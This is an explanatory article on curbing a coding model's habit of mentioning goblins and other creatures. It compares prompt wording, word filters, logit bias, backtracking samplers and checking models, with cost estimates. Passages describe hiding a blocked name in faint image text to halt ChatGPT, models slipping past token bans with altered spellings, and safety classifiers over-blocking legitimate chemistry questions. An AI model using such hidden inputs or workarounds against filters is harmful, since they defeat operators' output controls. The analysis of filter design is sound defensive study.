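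### Is it better to say what to do?

Prompting guides often recommend saying what the model should do instead of what it should avoid. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) advises developers to state the target first and to keep "do not" for hard boundaries, such as not running destructive commands without confirmation. It recommends asking for three bullets of under twenty words each over writing "Do not make the answer verbose." The ban on creatures is a style preference that OpenAI phrased as a hard boundary, so by this standard OpenAI should have described the style it wanted. Many developers ignore the advice, since about 31% of the prompts in *Prompts in the Wild* contain at least one negative instruction.

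In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording of a word-count requirement matters. They gave models 100 short tasks, each requiring an answer of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and phrased the requirement in six ways. Each model answered every version three times. The table shows how often eleven models, including GPT-5.5, produced exactly the right number of words.

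| Wording of the rule | Correct length |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 49.5% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words" | 39.0% |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words" | 40.8% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 28.9% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" | 46.9% |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" | 50.1% |

The positive wording beat most of the negative ones, but two did about as well. The researchers then tested other versions of the positive rule on nine of the models. The original scored 54.9%. A longer positive sentence scored 48.2%, and a positive sentence with the number at the end scored 36.7%, close to the 33.8% for the worst "avoid" wording. So length and word order may explain much of the apparent penalty for negative wording. Positive wording is a reasonable default, but this study doesn't show that "don't"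 itself causes worse results.

It also tested counting. "Exactly eight words" and "no more or fewer than eight words" require the same thing, but a ban on goblins has no positive equivalent. The nearest would be something like "describe faults in plain technical language". That wording names no creature, so it can't prime the model to mention one, and it covers creatures missing from OpenAI's list, such as imps and swamp creatures. But it would also discourage helpful metaphors, and it does nothing about ovens.

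A developer could also keep the ban but leave out the creatures' names. Rana suggests forbidding a category ("do not mention any cities") instead of a word, but did not test it. Ramnauth and Scassellati's results are some evidence that this can work, since their indirect instructions led a model to avoid white bears without using the words "white bear". OpenAI's line includes both names and a category, which makes it clear but keeps any priming the names cause. Since OpenAI can edit the file at any time, it could easily compare the two versions on real traffic.

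### Other companies' banned words

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, bans "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" on the grounds that Claude is honest by default and such words come off as disingenuous. The same three words appear in Willison's earlier comparison of the prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so Anthropic has relied on a written ban for more than one model.

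Anthropic's ban is easier to get right than OpenAI's. An answer almost never needs the word "genuinely", so the model can drop it everywhere with little loss, and the published sentence has no exception for relevant uses. It also includes an instruction to state the point directly instead. Claude could still mishandle a request to proofread a letter containing "honestly", but that is a much smaller problem than being unable to name animals in a wildlife database.

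Anthropic's ban has the same gap in coverage as the Codex line. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the prompts apply to its website and mobile apps, but updates to them don't apply to the API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, adds that some parts of the apps' prompts are unpublished, so outsiders can't see every instruction that affects Claude's style.

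In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic also included a sample answer in which Claude declines to draw a copyrighted character and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison sent the request from the example, Claude offered the axolotl in nearly the same words. He wondered whether the model would now mention axolotls slightly more often in general. We can't tell from his single test, since he repeated the example's own request, but a company that wants fewer animals in its model's answers should probably keep them out of its examples too.

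OpenAI's experience with the em dash shows how badly such a ban can fail. ChatGPT used the dash so often that readers took it as a sign of machine writing, and users who told it to stop had little success, according to heise online's article *Sam Altman*. On 14 November 2025, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT "finally" obeyed if people put the request in their custom instructions, a settings field whose text is included in every conversation. OpenAI confirmed this and said the dashes would not disappear by default.

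According to the announcement, a plain instruction about a single punctuation mark did not work for a long time, and neither Altman's post nor OpenAI's confirmation gave a compliance rate for the improved version. A model can therefore interpret a ban correctly and still break it, and how reliably it complies depends on its training as well as the wording. Digital Trends also warned that asking for no em dashes in an ordinary message might work less reliably than the custom instruction. If the same applies to creatures, a ban may work less reliably when a user types "no more goblins" in the middle of a conversation than when it is in the product's system prompt.

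## Can a word filter remove creatures without damaging legitimate answers?

A word filter can remove nearly every creature on its list, but in a general-purpose product it damages too many legitimate answers to be worth using on its own. It works much better in a product where creatures almost never belong, or when it can first check whether the word appears in the user's material.

A filter can search the finished answer for listed words, block certain tokens while the model writes, or let the model write a listed word and then go back and make it choose again.

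### Searching the finished answer

Vaughan (2026), in *The Goblin Incident*, published a filter for Codex, a short script that runs after Codex edits a file. It searches for this pattern:

`\b(goblin|gremlin|raccoon|troll|ogre|pigeon)\b`

The bars separate the alternatives, and `\b` matches a word boundary, where a letter, digit or underscore meets something else. The script ignores case, so it also finds "Goblin" and "GOBLIN".

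The pattern lists the six creatures from OpenAI's instruction in the singular and requires a word boundary after each name. The "s" in "goblins" prevents a match, so "because ovens are filthy little goblins" gets through. A variable called `goblin_count` also gets through, because the underscore counts as part of the word, while a file called `goblin.py` triggers the script. An optional "s" would fix the plural, but "trolling" and `goblin_count` would need their own entries.

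Removing the word boundaries would catch all of these forms, but it would also match unrelated words. "Progress" contains "ogre" and "controller" contains "troll", so a filter that deleted the matching letters would produce "prss" and "coner". Users of this product often read both words. Programmers call this the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name early profanity filters blocked. The usual solution is to match whole words and list every form, which is manageable for six creatures.

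The filter also needs a way to handle matches. Deleting the word leaves the sentence incomplete ("ovens are filthy little"). Replacing it with a neutral noun often works for a tic, as in "ovens are filthy little things", but in a bug report about a game, the same replacement removes the name of the creature that drops its gold twice. Vaughan's script leaves the text unchanged and asks the user to review the edit. This is the mildest option, though someone who maintains a raccoon database would have to confirm many edits.

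Blocking the whole answer is the harshest option, and OpenAI has used it. In late November 2024, people discovered that the name "David Mayer" made ChatGPT end the chat with an error message. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reported that this happened in any context and attributed it to a hard-coded filter between the model and the user. According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, putting the name anywhere in the prompt was enough to trigger the error, and the names of two law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, had the same effect.

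OpenAI probably had a serious reason for the list of blocked names. The first name on it was likely Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery. If a single false accusation can lead to a lawsuit, blocking every harmless answer about the same person may be justified. The block on "David Mayer", however, was a mistake. OpenAI told the Guardian that one of its tools had wrongly flagged the name, and it lifted the block, but several other names still triggered the error, as The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported.

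Many people are called David Mayer, and Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes one. The block also let strangers interfere with answers. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, put the name in faint type in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped without any visible reason. A goblin filter that blocked whole answers would have the same weakness, since one mention of a goblin in a project's documentation could stop every answer that quotes it. The name filter applied only to ChatGPT and didn't affect developers using OpenAI's API, so it had the same kind of coverage gap as the instruction in Codex.

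### What breaks in a coding project

A wrong replacement makes a chat answer read badly, but in a coding agent it can stop the agent from finishing its task. Codex writes both prose for the user and tool calls, which are text that other software carries out, such as a command to run a test or an edit to a file.

Suppose a project tracks raccoons and the filter replaces "raccoon" with "item". A command to open `raccoon-sightings.csv` becomes a command to open `item-sightings.csv`, which doesn't exist. File edits can fail too. An edit usually quotes a few existing lines so the editing tool can find the right place, and if the filter changes a word in those lines, the tool finds no match. The model would probably read the error message, try again and run into the same filter.

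Three of the six creatures on OpenAI's list share their names with software that a programmer might ask Codex to install. Gremlin is a query language for graph databases, OGRE is a 3D graphics engine, and Pigeon is a code generator for Flutter, Google's toolkit for building apps. A filter could also damage quotations, because an error message or a passage from *The Hobbit* needs to be exact.

A developer could exempt tool calls and filter only the prose. That would prevent most of the breakage, but it would also let through creature words in code comments and variable names, which the model writes through tool calls. The filter could instead parse the code and change only the comments, but a comment such as "skip raccoons without a tag" would still lose its meaning. Wu and colleagues recommend that researchers annotate reasoning, final answers and tool calls separately when they study verbal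 tics. A filter needs the same separation, and it need not change reasoning that the user never sees.

### The filter on the invented traffic

In the invented traffic, a filter that recognises every form of the listed words changes 5,000 answers. Of these, 2,000 contain tics and 3,000 use the words legitimately, so the filter's precision is 40% and its false-removal rate is 100%. It misses the 1,000 tics that use unlisted creatures, a miss rate of 33%.

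Whether a filter's damage to legitimate answers is acceptable depends on how bad a damaged answer is compared with a missed tic. If one damaged answer does as much harm as k missed tics, the filter does more good than harm only when it removes more than k tics for every legitimate answer it damages, which means its precision must be above k/(1 + k).

| Harm of one damaged answer, in missed tics (k) | Precision the filter needs |
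|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 20 | 95% |

At 40% precision, the filter does more harm than good even if breaking an answer is no worse than leaving a goblin in it (k = 1). For code, breaking the answer is surely much worse, so k is well above 1.

A longer list would catch more tics, but it could also lower the precision further. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" in GPT-5.5's training examples were legitimate. If the same is true of the answers people get, a filter that included "frog" would damage more than one legitimate answer for every tic it removed. The share in Codex may be different, but other animals would clearly be worse. An instruction can cover them with the phrase "other animals or creatures" because the model can interpret it. A filter would have to list them one by one, and a complete list would include "python", "mouse" and "bug", which are common programming terms.

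A filter can do much better, without having to interpret the text, if it first checks the input and leaves a creature alone when its name already appears in the user's request or files. Suppose this is true of 2,700 of the 3,000 legitimate uses. The filter would then change 2,000 tics and 300 legitimate answers, which gives a precision of 87% and a false-removal rate of 10%. The 2,700 is a guess, but most people who want a raccoon in the answer have probably mentioned one.

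The check has to ignore the system prompt, since the Codex prompt contains all six names. Even then, the filter would remove goblin henchmen from the story about the sorcerer's castle, because the request never mentions goblins. If the user is working on a goblin game, the filter would let every goblin through, including one in a metaphor about the payment code. A single goblin joke from the user would have the same effect for the rest of the conversation.

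### Forbidding tokens during generation

A filter can also act before a word is generated, by changing the scores, called logits, that determine the probability of each possible next token. For some of its models, OpenAI offers developers a setting called `logit_bias`, which adds a number between −100 and 100 to the score of any token they choose. Adding b multiplies the token's odds against any other token by e^b. A bias of −8 makes a token about 3,000 times less likely relative to the alternatives, and −100 effectively sets its probability to zero.

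The ban applies to tokens, though, and a word is often split into several. Model families split words differently, so the splits in this table are made up for illustration. The symbol ␣ marks a space, which tokenisers usually attach to the start of the following word.

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| goblin, in mid-sentence | `␣gob` `lin` |
| goblins, in mid-sentence | `␣gob` `lins` |
| Goblin, at the start of a line | `G` `ob` `lin` |
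| GOBLIN, at the start of a line | `GO` `BL` `IN` |
| spawn_goblin | `spawn` `_g` `ob` `lin` |

Banning `␣gob` stops a model from writing "goblin" or "goblins" in mid-sentence, but it also blocks "goblet" and "gobbledygook" if they begin with the same token. The other three forms get through. Banning `lin` as well would stop two of them, along with every other word the tokeniser builds from that piece, and the model might already have written "gob" before it reached the ban. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025), a paper on removing overused phrases from language models, gives the example of "catatonic". If it splits into "cat" and "atonic", banning the first token blocks every word that starts with that token.

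Even a word that is a single token needs several entries in a ban list. In a help article, OpenAI bans "time" with two token IDs, one for the word with a space before it and one for the word without. Punctuation can need many more. The script in sam-paech's *squash the em-dash* needs 54 token IDs to suppress the longer dashes in a GPT-4o model, because the vocabulary has separate tokens for cases such as a dash followed by "and", a dash after a full stop and a dash before a line break.

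A list of token IDs also fails on a model with a different tokeniser. The post *Feedback on OpenAI API Documentation* notes that the help article's two IDs for "time", 2435 and 640, came from GPT-3, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 1712 and 892. A developer who reused the old list with the newer models would ban two unrelated tokens and still allow "time". An instruction, by contrast, keeps its meaning when copied to a new model.

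The model can also spell a banned word another way. *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias* lists GPT-3's most likely tokens after a question about the capital of France. When the listed logarithms are converted to probabilities, " Paris" had 41% and "par", without a capital or a space, had 13%. With " Paris" banned, the model could still write "par" and then "is". Paech and colleagues cite a machine translation benchmark by Jon and colleagues (2023) in which models got around bans with small spelling changes and related forms of the word.

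*I Tried to Make AI Writing Sound Human by Banning AI Words* describes a July 2026 test in which Schmalbach asked DeepSeek V4 Flash to edit eight AI-written articles without changing any facts, once normally and once with a bias of −8 on a list of typical AI words. The original articles contained 264 of these words and the versions edited under the ban contained 180, about a third fewer. Editing under the ban removed the hedge "appears" and changed an entity in one article, and introduced the ungrammatical phrase "That details why" in another. Schmalbach accepted six of the eight articles edited under the ban and seven of the eight edited without it, which is too small a difference to mean much.

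Making words 3,000 times less likely left two thirds of them in place, probably because the model was mostly copying. The articles edited without the ban shared about 98% of their five-word sequences with the originals. A model that is copying can give the next word such a high probability that the word remains the most likely choice even after the penalty. This would help a creature ban keep file names and quotations, which are also copied. A penalty of −100 offers no such protection. When Schmalbach tried it, every listed word disappeared, and the model then repeated the same text until it reached its output limit.

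People outside OpenAI can't use this method on the model with the goblins. Schmalbach sent requests with `logit_bias` to nine OpenAI models, including GPT-5.5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, and all returned an error. One provider of another model accepted the setting but silently ignored it, so developers should first test a ban on a word the model is certain to use. OpenAI could apply a ban internally, but shared tokens would still be a problem.

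### Going back and choosing again

Backtracking avoids the shared tokens by waiting until the model has written the whole word. The sampler, which is the part of the software that picks each token, keeps a record of the probabilities at every step. In the version that Paech and colleagues built, it works like this:

1. The model writes as usual, and the sampler checks the text for listed words and phrases.
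2. When one appears, the sampler returns to the point where it began.
3. It lowers the probability of the token that started the word, using p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s), where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1.
4. It discards any candidate that is much less likely than the best one, and picks again from the rest.
5. If it picks the same token again, it lets the word stand, so that it doesn't go round in circles.

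This method doesn't block "goblet", because the sampler acts only on the complete word "goblin". Like Vaughan's pattern, it requires a word boundary on each side, so "goblins" needs its own entry.

The last two steps let a listed word through when nothing else fits. Paech and colleagues give the example of an essay about tapestry weaving, with "tapestry" on the list and s = 0.2. After "The art of", the model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "mural", 0.0005. The ban divides the probability of "tapestry" by 100, to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about a twentieth as likely, and the sampler in this example discards any candidate less than a tenth as likely as the best one. That leaves only "tapestry", so the word stays in the essay.

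It follows from the same numbers that, at this strength, a listed word always returns if it was more than 1,000 times as likely as the most likely alternative, and never returns if it was less than 10 times as likely. In between, its return depends on chance, with even odds at 100 times. At s = 0.4, the limits rise to 100,000 and 1,000 times.

This makes the model's certainty a rough test of whether the word belongs. A coding agent opening the only data file in a raccoon project has practically one way to continue, so the ban allows "raccoon". Many nouns could follow "ovens are filthy little", so the ban blocks "goblin". It would also block the goblins in the sorcerer's castle, but "guards" would do nearly as well there, so this seems a small loss. The test fails when a tic becomes predictable. If a model has called the same bug "the goblin" ten times in a session, the eleventh may be close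 to certain, and the ban will allow it.

Paech and colleagues compared the sampler with token banning on Google's Gemma 3 12B, using lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 overused words and phrases. The model wrote 1,000 pieces of creative writing under each condition, and GPT-5 graded them on spelling, coherence, repetition and similar criteria. The sampler removed all the listed patterns, and the writing scored slightly higher than the unmodified model's 68 out of 100. Token banning was already unusable with 2,000 patterns, and at 8,000 the score fell to 28, with severe repetition and misspellings. In a separate test, the sampler at s = 0.4 removed about 90% of the listed patterns in ordinary writing, but still let the model use a phrase when the prompt asked for a short story containing it exactly three times.

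Those results are encouraging for backtracking, but the collapse of token banning is weak evidence about how a ban on six creatures would perform. The long lists contained ordinary words such as "flickered" and "leaned", and a token ban on a phrase blocks the phrase's first token everywhere. The tests also used fiction, where almost any replacement will do. Renaming a princess from Elara to Nadia does a story no harm, but a program breaks if `goblin_id` becomes `imp_id` in one place and not in another. A prompt that demands a phrase three times is also a much clearer request for it than a mention of a raccoon in a project's files.

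The table below compares the methods on the invented traffic. It assumes that soft backtracking removes 90% of listed tics, as it did with Gemma, and that the model is certain enough of the word in the same 2,700 legitimate answers where the user's material contains it.

| Method | Answers changed | Precision | Miss rate | False-removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace every listed word | 5,000 | 40% | 33% | 100% |
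| Replace it unless the input contains it | 2,300 | 87% | 33% | 10% |
| Backtracking with a soft ban | 2,100 | 86% | 40% | 10% |

The methods in the last two rows perform about equally well, so a simple check of the input may work as well as a new sampler, which is harder to build.

Backtracking also takes time. Paech and colleagues measured 69% fewer tokens per second with 1,000 patterns on the list and 96% fewer with 8,000, which they call worst cases. A list of six creatures would trigger it far less often. If each of the 5,000 answers with a listed word caused one retry that threw away 20 tokens, and answers averaged 1,000 tokens, the discarded text would be 0.01% of the total. Their program is also slower because it generates text in chunks and checks each one, but a company that built the check into its own software could avoid most of that delay.

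### What gets past any list

The sampler goes back only as far as the start of the banned word. After it removes "goblin", the text still ends with "ovens are filthy little", and the model may well complete the phrase with "monsters". Longer patterns would help. Paech and colleagues' sampler also accepts phrases and regular expressions, which they used to eliminate sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" from a small model's output.

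A pattern for this habit could match "little" followed by a creature, with up to two words between them. Of six examples that appeared in the press, four fit: the filthy little goblins, the "Brutal little goblin of a dynamic", the "little perf gremlin" and the "Tragic little digital swamp creature". "Goblin with a flashlight" and "goblin bandwidth" don't. On a match, the sampler would return to "little", which gives the model more room to finish the sentence another way. The pattern wouldn't match a mention of a goblin camp in a game. Six examples are too few to base a rule on, but OpenAI could find better ones in its traffic.

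The model also replaces banned phrases with new ones. In the forum thread *[Reproducible] gpt-3.5-turbo logit_bias -100 not functioning*, a developer who wanted to stop refusals that began with "I'm sorry" banned the token " sorry", but the model still refused, now beginning with "I'm afraid I cannot". Because new overused phrases emerge once the first are gone, Paech and colleagues designed a procedure that finds such phrases, bans them, generates new text and searches again. If a quarter of the 2,000 listed tics in the invented traffic came back as imps and other unlisted creatures, the miss rate of a filter that removes them would rise from 33% to 50%. A filter that always substitutes the same neutral noun in the finished text avoids this problem, because the model doesn't choose the replacement.

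An older experiment shows how little a word list can achieve when the problem is larger than the words. For *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), researchers had GPT-2 continue 100,000 pieces of text, 25 times each, and used a classifier to score the results for toxicity. Setting the probability of every word on a public list of profanity and slurs to zero reduced the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations scored as toxic from 48% to 43% for harmless prompts, and from 88% to 81% for toxic ones. The researchers warn that their classifier may rely too much on particular words. If so, removing the swearwords should have lowered the scores more than the toxicity itself, and the real improvement was even smaller.

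Creature metaphors depend on particular words more than toxicity does, so a filter should do better against goblins than it did there.

### Where a filter is enough

A plain filter works well in a narrow product where creatures rarely belong. Suppose a bank's chat assistant produces 2,000 tics with listed words and only 30 legitimate uses. Precision is then 98.5%, and the filter is worth having unless one damaged answer is worse than about 67 missed tics. The legitimate uses might include answers about trolls or the "pigeon drop", an old confidence trick. A filter may be less safe for a home insurer, whose customers might report raccoons in the attic. A company can check this before it switches a filter on by counting how often the listed words occur in its customers' messages.

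Codex has many kinds of users, including people who write games, but a single project often has a narrow purpose. A team that builds payroll software could add the plurals to Vaughan's script, install it, and hardly ever see a false alarm, while a game studio would leave it out. Each team knows whether creatures belong in its code, and it can make this choice without access to the model. But the script does nothing for the many users who will never install it.

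A filter that only flags answers doesn't damage them. In the invented traffic, it would flag 5,000 answers in a million, few enough for a second model to read each one in context.

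## Can a second model check and correct the answers?

A second model can probably remove most unwanted creatures and leave most legitimate ones alone, and it takes little extra compute if it reads only the answers that a word list has flagged. Checking every answer takes far more compute, and it may change more good answers than bad ones because unwanted creatures are rare. The main risk is that the second model shares the first one's tendency to mention creatures and so fails to flag one that doesn't belong, such as a goblin in an oven.

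### How the loop works

A verifier does its work after the first model has written an answer and before the user sees it:

1. The first model writes the answer.
2. The verifier reads the user's request, the answer and a rule about creatures.
3. For each creature word, it judges whether the request or the user's material gives a reason for it.
4. If every creature has a reason, the answer goes to the user. If not, the verifier rewrites the phrase or sends the answer back to the first model.
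5. A changed answer goes through the check again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

Attempts are limited because the first model might replace the goblin with an imp, and then the imp with a gremlin. After two attempts, it is probably best to let the answer through.

The verifier's rule isn't in the first model's input, so, unlike the line in the Codex prompt, it can't make that model more likely to mention goblins by naming them. The verifier loses this advantage if it sends the answer back with a note such as "remove the goblin". It can avoid this by rewriting the phrase itself or asking for a new answer without giving a reason.

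The forum commenter who defended OpenAI's list called this kind of second model "adversarial", meaning that its job is to find faults in the first model's work, though in AI security the word usually refers to attackers. Such a model may find faults that aren't there, so its instructions also have to warn it against false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the models that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical weapons. One prompt in the paper tells the checking model to flag any conversation it can't make sense of, then warns it not to be overzealous about an innocent cake recipe.

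Somebody still has to put the rule into words or examples, as the commenter rightly said. The Codex line would be a poor choice, because a verifier that applied the line's exception literally would remove the goblin henchmen from the sorcerer's castle.

A verifier's rule can be much longer than a line in a system prompt, and much of it should describe what to allow. Sharma and colleagues generated training examples from a list of forbidden topics and a list of harmless ones. Adding the harmless examples improved the classifiers' detection of attacks by more than 40%, probably because they marked the boundary between harmless and forbidden topics. A harmless list for creatures might include animals in the user's files, software names such as Gremlin, quotations, fiction, jokes the user started, and idioms such as "the elephant in the room".

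### Three kinds of verifier

A small trained classifier reads a text and returns a score, such as the probability that it contains an unwanted creature. It is very cheap to run. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) describes a classifier that sorted refusals by type for about half a cent per 1,000 verdicts, compared with about $10 for GPT-4o, which had to read a 4,000-token prompt each time. The classifier agreed with the majority of human annotators 52.47% of the time, compared with 52.10% for the best general model. Those prices are old, and agreement of about 52% suggests the categories were hard to tell apart, but the classifier was some 2,000 times cheaper than GPT-4o with no loss of accuracy. However, a classifier needs labelled examples, has to be retrained when the rule changes, and can't rewrite the sentences it flags.

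A general model can apply a written rule the same day, explain its verdicts and correct the answers, but the rule still needs testing. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to label thousands of answers as compliance, refusal or ambiguous. Instead of matching keywords, the researchers gave the model written criteria, including six rulings for the cases where keywords fail most often. Before the full run, they tried it on 100 answers and read the model's reasons. A team checking for mentions of goblins could do the same in an afternoon.

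Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers trained from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, with a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written prompt. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less to run, even when the larger model had 32 examples in its prompt. Training a classifier is therefore probably worth the trouble for a permanent rule and heavy traffic, but a general model with a written rule seems more sensible for a verbal tic that may be gone in the next model.

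The first model can also check its own answer. This needs no extra model, and if the check happens in the same conversation, the model doesn't have to process the earlier text from scratch. But any goblins earlier in the conversation make another one look normal. Checking in a fresh conversation, with only the request and the answer, removes those earlier goblins, but the model keeps any habit it learned in training.

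### Does it take twice the power?

The commenter's guess of twice the power is hard to check directly, because companies don't publish how much electricity each answer uses. Price is the best available proxy, but it is a rough one because it also reflects profit and promotional discounts.

OpenAI's *API Pricing* page gives GPT-5.5's price as $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI raises prices for GPT-5.6 Sol and gpt-oss-20b on OpenRouter* (2026) shows that it was still the same in mid-November 2026. An answer with 4,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output therefore costs $0.05. The verifier's added cost, as a share of the answer's cost, is:

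(f × [(N + M) × v_in + V × v_out] + r × M × v_out) / (N × w_in + M × w_out)

- N, M and V are the numbers of tokens in the input, the answer and the verdict.
- w_in and w_out are the first model's prices per token, and v_in and v_out are the verifier's.
- f is the share of answers that the verifier checks, and r is the share that it rewrites in full.

The table uses a verdict of ten tokens and assumes that the verifier checks every answer.

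| Verifier for a GPT-5.5 answer | Added cost |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, verdict only | 51% |
| GPT-5.5, rewriting every answer in full | 111% |
| A model at a tenth of the price, verdict only | 5% |
| GPT-6 Luna, verdict only | 1% |

The commenter's "twice" is thus about right for a verifier that costs as much as the first model and rewrites every answer, but a ban on goblins doesn't need one like that. A verifier at a tenth of the price is realistic. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.1 Terra With 50% Lower API Pricing, And Improved Capabilities* puts Terra at a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's price per token, and Luna is far cheaper, at $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens on OpenAI's price list. For the newest models, Exame's *GPT-6.2 Astra e Sol* (2026) gives prices of $8 and $40 for Astra and $2 and $10 for Sol, so a verdict from Sol would add 14% to the cost of an Astra answer.

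These figures assume that the verifier answers without reasoning first. When Sharma and colleagues had a model reason before judging an output, it wrote about 250 tokens on average. That much reasoning would raise the 51% in the table to about 66%. A cheap model can lose much of its cost advantage this way. At a tenth of GPT-5.5's price, 2,000 tokens of reasoning would raise the added cost from 5% to 17%. Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) argue in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* that the cost per task matters more than the cost per token.

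The commenter's guess is closer to the truth for long conversations. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Sharma and colleagues found an average of 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output. At GPT-5.5's prices, a verifier that read all of this would add 87% to the cost of the answer. GPT-5.5 has a lower price, $0.50 per million tokens, for cached input, which is text the model has recently processed. If that price applied to the conversation for the first model but not for the verifier, the check would cost about 3.6 times as much as the answer. If it applied for both, the check would add 47%.

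A verifier for creature words doesn't need the whole conversation, though. It can work from the suspicious paragraph and the lines around each match found by the same search of the user's material that improves a word filter. If these come to 500 tokens, the 87% falls to about 2%. The verifier should also get the user's latest message, to cover requests such as the story about the sorcerer's castle.

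### Delay

Most chat products stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. They can't do this if a verifier has to read the complete answer first. At 50 tokens per second, a 1,000-token answer takes 20 seconds to write, so the user would wait 20 seconds, plus the time for the check, before seeing any text. With streaming, the first words would appear almost at once.

Holding back one sentence at a time is less annoying, because a sentence of 25 tokens takes half a second to generate. Holding text back only when a listed word appears is better still, because answers without creature words stream as usual. In a coding agent the user doesn't read every step, but one extra second on each of 200 calls adds more than three minutes.

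Anthropic's output classifier estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and stops the stream when the estimate passes a threshold. Sharma and colleagues cut off 10,000 answers to attacks at the points where the classifier would have stopped them, and found harmful information in only 117 of the shortened answers. Stopping the stream works much better for blocking weapons information than for banning creature words, because a user waiting for a bug fix would rather get an answer that mentions a goblin than half an answer. Errors in the surrounding software can also easily undo a good classifier. During the team's first test with outside attackers, a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens, or several sentences, after the classifier had flagged an answer.

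Some checks run after the answer has gone out. *Exstill* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, a model that reasons about whether content breaks a policy, sometimes runs this way to avoid delays. Such a check would be too late to stop a goblin from reaching the user, but it could remove the goblin from the stored conversation before the next turn, so the model would not continue from text that already contains one.

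### Checking everything or only the suspicious answers

A verifier can raise a false alarm on an answer that mentions a creature legitimately or on one that mentions no creature at all. The second kind is so common in the invented traffic that even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a verifier reads all million answers, misses 5% of the 3,000 tics and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 997,000 answers. It catches 2,850 tics and raises 4,985 false alarms, so nearly two thirds of its interventions are mistakes.

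It works much better to have the verifier read only the answers that a word list flags. This is called a cascade: a check that takes little compute decides what goes to one that takes more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea back to a 2001 method for finding objects in pictures, whose first layer took little compute and threw out most of the picture. Here, the filter that flags 5,000 answers can be the first layer. If the verifier again misses 5% of the tics it sees, it catches 1,900 of the 2,000 listed ones. The 3,000 legitimate uses are harder to judge than ordinary answers, so the table uses an assumed false alarm rate of 5%, or 150 answers.

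Tics that use unlisted creature words never reach this verifier. A wider list could include every animal and monster in a dictionary. Suppose this list flags 20,000 answers, including all 3,000 tics.

| What the verifier reads | Answers read | Tics caught | False alarms | Precision | Miss rate | Added cost at the same price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 1,000,000 | 2,850 | 4,985 | 36% | 5% | 51% |
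| Answers with a listed word | 5,000 | 1,900 | 150 | 93% | 37% | 0.3% |
| Answers flagged by a wider list | 20,000 | 2,850 | 850 | 77% | 5% | 1% |

The cost column excludes rewriting, which adds less than half a percentage point in every row because so few answers need it. At these prices, the cheapest verifier may well be the wrong choice, since paying ten times as much for better verdicts on 5,000 answers barely changes the total.

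The wider list catches 950 more tics than the short list but raises 700 more false alarms, so it is better only if a damaged answer is less than about 1.4 times as bad as a missed tic. The extra false alarms come from answers that use words like "mouse" and "python" but mention no creature. Most of them would do no harm if the verifier could change only a phrase in the prose and had to leave code alone, so under that restriction the wider list looks like the better choice.

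A cascade saves less when many answers mention creatures. *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (2024) calculates the savings from the price of the cheap check, how far the checks can run in parallel, and the share of cases that reach the expensive model. If most cases do, the cascade can cost more than using the expensive model alone. A word list costs practically nothing, so only the share matters here. If 60% of a game studio's answers mention goblins, a same-priced verifier adds about 30% to the bill. The verifier's flags are also less reliable with this traffic. With 300 tics for every 3,000 legitimate uses, the same error rates give 285 catches and 150 false alarms, a precision of 66%.

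### What Anthropic measured

The best measurements for checking the invented error rates come from Anthropic's safety classifiers. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues put one classifier on the input and another on the output of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In an automated test, this cut the share of attacks that got through from 86% to less than 5%. The classifiers increased refusals on ordinary Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. They added 23.7% to the computing cost, which the researchers also estimated from prices. By the researchers' token counts, about 97% of what the two classifiers read was the conversation and 3% was the answer.

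An earlier version refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic because the team had set it to block as much as possible, so the refusal rate depends on the threshold as well as the model.

The false alarms were concentrated in legitimate conversations about chemistry. Of 1,000 chemistry conversations, the classifiers blocked an additional 3.4% that Claude would have answered. They blocked 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, an expert-level test, compared with 1.50% of the easier ones in MMLU. A creature verifier would probably have the same trouble with wildlife databases and fantasy games. A false alarm rate of 5% is therefore a plausible guess for legitimate uses, but the true rate could be several times higher. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same detection rate, which is another reason to use a good model for the few answers that need a verdict.

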